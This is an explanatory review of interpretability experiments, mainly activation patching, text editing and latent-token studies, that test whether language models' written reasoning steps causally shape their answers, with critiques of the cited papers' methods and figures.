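The free version includes the patch's effects through later text. The fixed version excludes them and measures only how the patched states affect later tokens through attention, so an essential step could show no effect. In the free version, a small disturbance can redirect the text and change the answer for reasons unrelated to Texas or California. One solution is to predict which answer the patch should produce and count only that answer.

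### Patching a step and predicting the answer

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) used this predicted-target scoring on questions about invented facts, which a model can't have learned in training. The prompt contains the facts and instructions to follow two to six relations in a row and write each intermediate entity as a numbered step.

For example, a prompt might contain the facts that Blick's guardian is Dorn, Dorn's teacher is Marl, and Fenn's teacher is Tosk. When asked for the teacher of Blick's guardian, the model should write "Dorn" and then "Marl". A second prompt changes one fact, so that Blick's guardian is Fenn. If the researcher moves the states for "Fenn" from the second prompt to the place where the model wrote "Dorn" in the first, the answer should become "Tosk", because the model can look up Fenn's teacher in the original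 prompt.

There were 50 questions for each number of hops and one altered prompt for every hop, or 1,000 altered prompts in all. Each test had three steps:

1. Run the altered prompt and record the states at the tokens where the model writes the new entity.
2. Run the original prompt up to the end of the same step, and replace the states at that step's entity in one layer.
3. Let the model continue freely and check whether it gives the predicted answer.

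The test used only questions that the model had answered correctly in the required format. Qwen3-4B did so for 224 of 250 questions. The table gives the main results for this model, with the patches to written steps made at layer 8 of 36.

| Intervention | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Patch the written step | 76.9% |
| Patch the same states into a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
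| Edit the text of the written step | 88.2% |

As a control, patching after the model had finished its answer changed nothing, as expected. Another control inserted an entity that came from a different question and did not appear in the prompt. The model gave that entity as its answer in only 1 to 15 percent of cases, so the patches did not usually work by making the model repeat whatever name they inserted.

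The result for the written step stayed between 75 and 79 percent for chains of two to six hops. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat the 83 percent for patching the original fact as the maximum a patch could achieve, and report that written steps reach about 96 percent of that maximum. The published percentages give 93 percent (76.9 / 83), which is still close. This is good evidence that Qwen3-4B uses most of its written steps on this task.

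As in other sweeps, the effect depended on the layer. It was 78.3 percent at layer 4 but had disappeared by layer 20, so someone who patched only layer 25 would wrongly conclude that the model did not use the steps it had written.

### Editing the text and patching the states

Editing the text is the more common test. The researcher replaces "Dorn" with "Fenn" in the model's written answer, deletes everything after that word and lets the model continue. In the cases where Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran both tests, 111 answers changed as predicted only after the edit and 14 only after the patch, a difference of 11.4 percentage points. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the model's answer depends on the written step.

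The difference could also mean that patching understates how much the model depends on the written step. A patch at layer 8 leaves the states in lower layers unchanged, so later tokens can still attend to "Dorn" there, while a text edit changes the word for every layer. Even patching the original fact produced the predicted answer less often than text editing did, which suggests that patches miss some of the dependence. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane object that after an edit the model may just reread its altered text, but rereading a step is one way of using it. Neither score is reliable enough to judge the other by.

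They also stress that the gap was widest on the easiest questions, at 20.2 points for two hops and 6.6 for six. The patching score stayed almost level, so the text-editing score must have fallen from about 95–99 percent to 82–86 percent. This is unsurprising because a longer chain has more lookups the model can get wrong. It is less clear why the patching score did not fall as well.

### Why the smaller model declines

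Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer after 54.8 percent of patches at its best middle layer. That rate fell from 68.4 percent on two-hop problems to 29.7 percent on six-hop problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this as a sign that a weaker model's written steps stop contributing to its answer when problems get harder.

Patching cannot be the only cause of the drop, because the text-editing score fell too. It was 9 to 19 points above the patching score throughout, so it dropped from at least 77 percent to at most 49 percent. But the scoring rule affects both tests. After a change to the first step of a six-hop question, the model must make five more correct lookups to reach the predicted answer. If it uses the new entity and then makes a mistake at step 5, the test counts the first step as unused.

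By a rough calculation, later mistakes could account for much of the decline, though probably not all of it. Only 120 of the smaller model's 250 runs were usable. If independent lookup errors caused every unusable run, the model got about 83 percent of lookups right. At that accuracy, a model that always used the changed step would score about 92 percent at two hops and 66 percent at six.

The decline reflects a weakness in the model, possibly in following a chain of lookups rather than in using what it has written. Checking only the next step would help distinguish these two weaknesses. If the model writes "Tosk" after the change to "Fenn", it has used the new entity, even if it makes mistakes in later steps.

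### Keeping the continuation fixed

An earlier experiment used the fixed version. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave models short arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The written solution computes B = 5, substitutes it to get A = 1 + 5, and ends with A = 6.

Researchers divided the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B into blocks, each covering one equation and four layers. They replaced one block at a time with states from a problem with different numbers, and counted how often the model's next digit changed to the other problem's digit. Replacing blocks in the written solution strongly affected the final answer, while replacing blocks in the problem statement had little effect. The effects came mainly from the equation being completed and the most recent equation that stated a needed number. For example, replacing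 the states for the written "B = 5" affected the "5" in "A = 1 + 5".

Probes gave similar results. The best probe for the final answer was right 17.9 percent of the time before the written solution began and 100 percent of the time during it. The model therefore doesn't seem to have worked out the answer in advance and then written a justification for it.

The design partly explains the patching result, because the fixed solution repeats every number the model needs, so the model has little need for the problem statement. Kudo and colleagues deliberately leave open whether states in the problem affect which steps the model writes. The 2026 experiment with free continuations supports the idea that models compute from their written steps, but its results for the smaller model show that this can't be assumed for every model or problem length.

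### Comparing runs with and without written steps

Another way to test written reasoning is to remove its effect by patching in states from a prompt without it. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, measured how far this lowered the log probability of the answer. Let D_steps be the drop from patching the positions of the written steps, and D_random the average drop from patching the same number of other positions. Negative drops count as zero. The index for one layer is

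index = max(0, D_steps − D_random) / (D_steps + D_random)

The index is also set to zero if both drops are tiny. If patching the steps lowers the log probability by 0.6 and patching random positions lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. If both lower it by 0.6, the index is zero, although the steps clearly matter. An index of zero therefore means only that the steps matter no more than other positions.

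Qwen3-4B had an average index of 0.0000 across its layers on 20 yes-or-no questions. The highest average among the 11 models in the table was 0.1230. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models often produce plausible reasoning without relying on it much.

This result need not contradict the 76.9 percent for the same model, because the experiments differ in almost every respect. The yes-or-no questions came with facts and reasoning from a dataset, so the model did not write the steps itself. It may also have known many of the answers already, which is impossible with invented facts. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over layers lowers the index further, because steps can lose their effect in later layers after the model has used them.

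The alignment of the two prompts is a more basic concern. The method copies states between positions with the same token number, but the prompt without steps is shorter because the answer directly follows the question. A position that holds a reasoning step in one prompt may therefore hold part of the answer in the other, or not exist there. In a further test on common misconceptions, the prompts contained the phrase "Let's think step by step" but no steps, so the near-zero index there is of little use for judging the role of written reasoning. The results table also has identical rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, probably by mistake. The zero for Qwen3-4B is weak evidence that the model bypasses its own reasoning.

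Some of the arithmetic results are more informative. They show that a single model's measured dependence on written steps can vary widely between problems. DialoGPT-large, an old conversational model, had an index of exactly zero on 5 of 20 word problems and 0.868 on another.

### Sequential patching

The states that matter in a written solution may be spread over many tokens. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested this on 32 word problems with Qwen2.5-0.5B in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They recorded every attention head's output at each token of a written solution. They then inserted these outputs one at a time into a run without written steps, always at the position after "The answer is".

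Inserting a single output did not meaningfully change the result. Dura and colleagues therefore grouped the tokens by part of speech, such as nouns and numbers, selected the three most effective heads for each group and inserted all their outputs together. They measured how far the model's predictions still differed from those in the run with steps, using a divergence that ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 0.693. They also compared the correct answer's lead over its closest competitor between runs and calculated how much of the difference the patch recovered.

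| Inserted outputs | Remaining divergence | Lead recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3865 | 0% |
| From the same problem | 0.2415 | 17.8% |
| From another problem | 0.2594 | 9.6% |
| Random numbers | 0.4018 | −0.3% |

As expected, the random control recovered nothing and left the predictions slightly further away. But the comparison was unequal because, for each head, the real search could draw on every token of the solution, while the random search had one set of numbers. Dura and colleagues also selected the heads on the same problem they scored, which favors the method with more candidates.

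Patching in outputs from other problems achieved 88 percent of the reduction in divergence but only 54 percent of the recovery in the correct answer's lead. Most of the shift in predictions is therefore not specific to the problem. It may reflect a general effect of answering after a written solution, such as greater confidence or a change in format. Outputs from the same problem may also have carried its finished answer, which the solution states near the end.

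A second experiment switched the selected heads off. When Dura and colleagues chose the heads by divergence, accuracy with written steps fell from 65.63 percent to zero. It fell to 12.50 percent when they switched off heads chosen with random numbers, and to 37.50 percent when they switched off the same number of arbitrary heads. The difference between zero and 12.50 percent is four of the 32 problems. Without written steps, and with heads chosen by divergence, switching off the heads chosen with random numbers (6.25 percent accuracy) did at least as much damage as switching off the targeted ones (12.50 percent). The switch-off test is therefore much weaker evidence for a special reasoning circuit than the patching test.

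### Models that reason in latent tokens

Some models take extra steps using latent tokens, which are vectors that go back into the model as inputs without first becoming text. A researcher can't edit these steps as text, so patching becomes more important.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI, a training method in which a model learns to reproduce the effect of written steps using a fixed number of latent tokens. Their main model had three layers and six latent tokens. It learned to update a number repeatedly:

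new state = old state × next input + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. In a two-hop problem, the model combines the first two inputs into an intermediate state, then combines that state with the third input. Liang and Pan corrupted the run by changing one input, then restored clean states at different positions.

With the second input changed, restoring the token that opens the latent sequence brought accuracy back to 100 percent at the best layer. Restoring the first latent token recovered about 80 percent of answers and the second about 70 percent in earlier layers, but restoring later latent tokens recovered none. With the third input changed, restoring latent tokens didn't help, but restoring the token just before the answer did. The model seems to compute the intermediate state early in the latent sequence and add the last input only at the end.

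The third and fourth latent tokens can supply the intermediate state, even though patching them alone did not repair a corrupted run. In another test, Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to the entire latent sequence, and accuracy fell to 3.8 percent. Leaving any one of the first four latent tokens available restored most of the lost accuracy. The patches probably failed because the answer position could still read corrupted copies from the other tokens.

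With four or more hops, the researchers could decode only the last one or two intermediate states. The arithmetic may explain why so few were enough. Multiplying by 10 mod 50 turns both 3 and 8 into 30, so the difference between them no longer matters. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 merge states in this way, so the model can often ignore much of what came before. When the modulus was a prime such as 41, no input merged states. Accuracy fell sharply, and the researchers could no longer decode even the last intermediate state. Liang and Pan found the same pattern with arbitrary lookup tables, which suggests that it does not depend on modular arithmetic.

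Each latent token therefore does not necessarily correspond to one hop. A researcher looking for "state containing" in one latent token and "capital of" in the next might find neither, because the model may compress or skip steps that a written solution would show. But this evidence comes from a tiny model trained on artificial tasks, so larger latent-reasoning models may behave differently.

### Relations located on direct answers

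Disabling three relational heads in a vision-language model reduced the accuracy of its answers to chance when it answered directly, but written reasoning restored it. The heads were therefore necessary only for answering directly. A model that writes out its steps can state a relation in words and read it back at a later position, which may let other heads take over from the disabled ones. The result alone does not show whether accuracy recovered this way.

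Heads found by patching direct answers therefore need a second test on the same questions with written reasoning, using the same number of arbitrary heads as a control. It would also help to disable the heads only while the model writes its steps and, in a separate run, only while it gives its final answer. If only the first intervention causes errors, the heads still supply the relation, but they do so during the written steps.

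The same problem affects attempts to steer a model. Suppose a patch at the end of "The capital of France is" reliably changes the model's answer from "Paris" to "French". If the model first writes "The question asks for the capital of France", a patch made before those words may no longer determine the answer, because they state the original relation again. To change the relation in a written solution, a researcher would have to patch the position where the model applies it, let the model continue, and check whether it gives the predicted answer.
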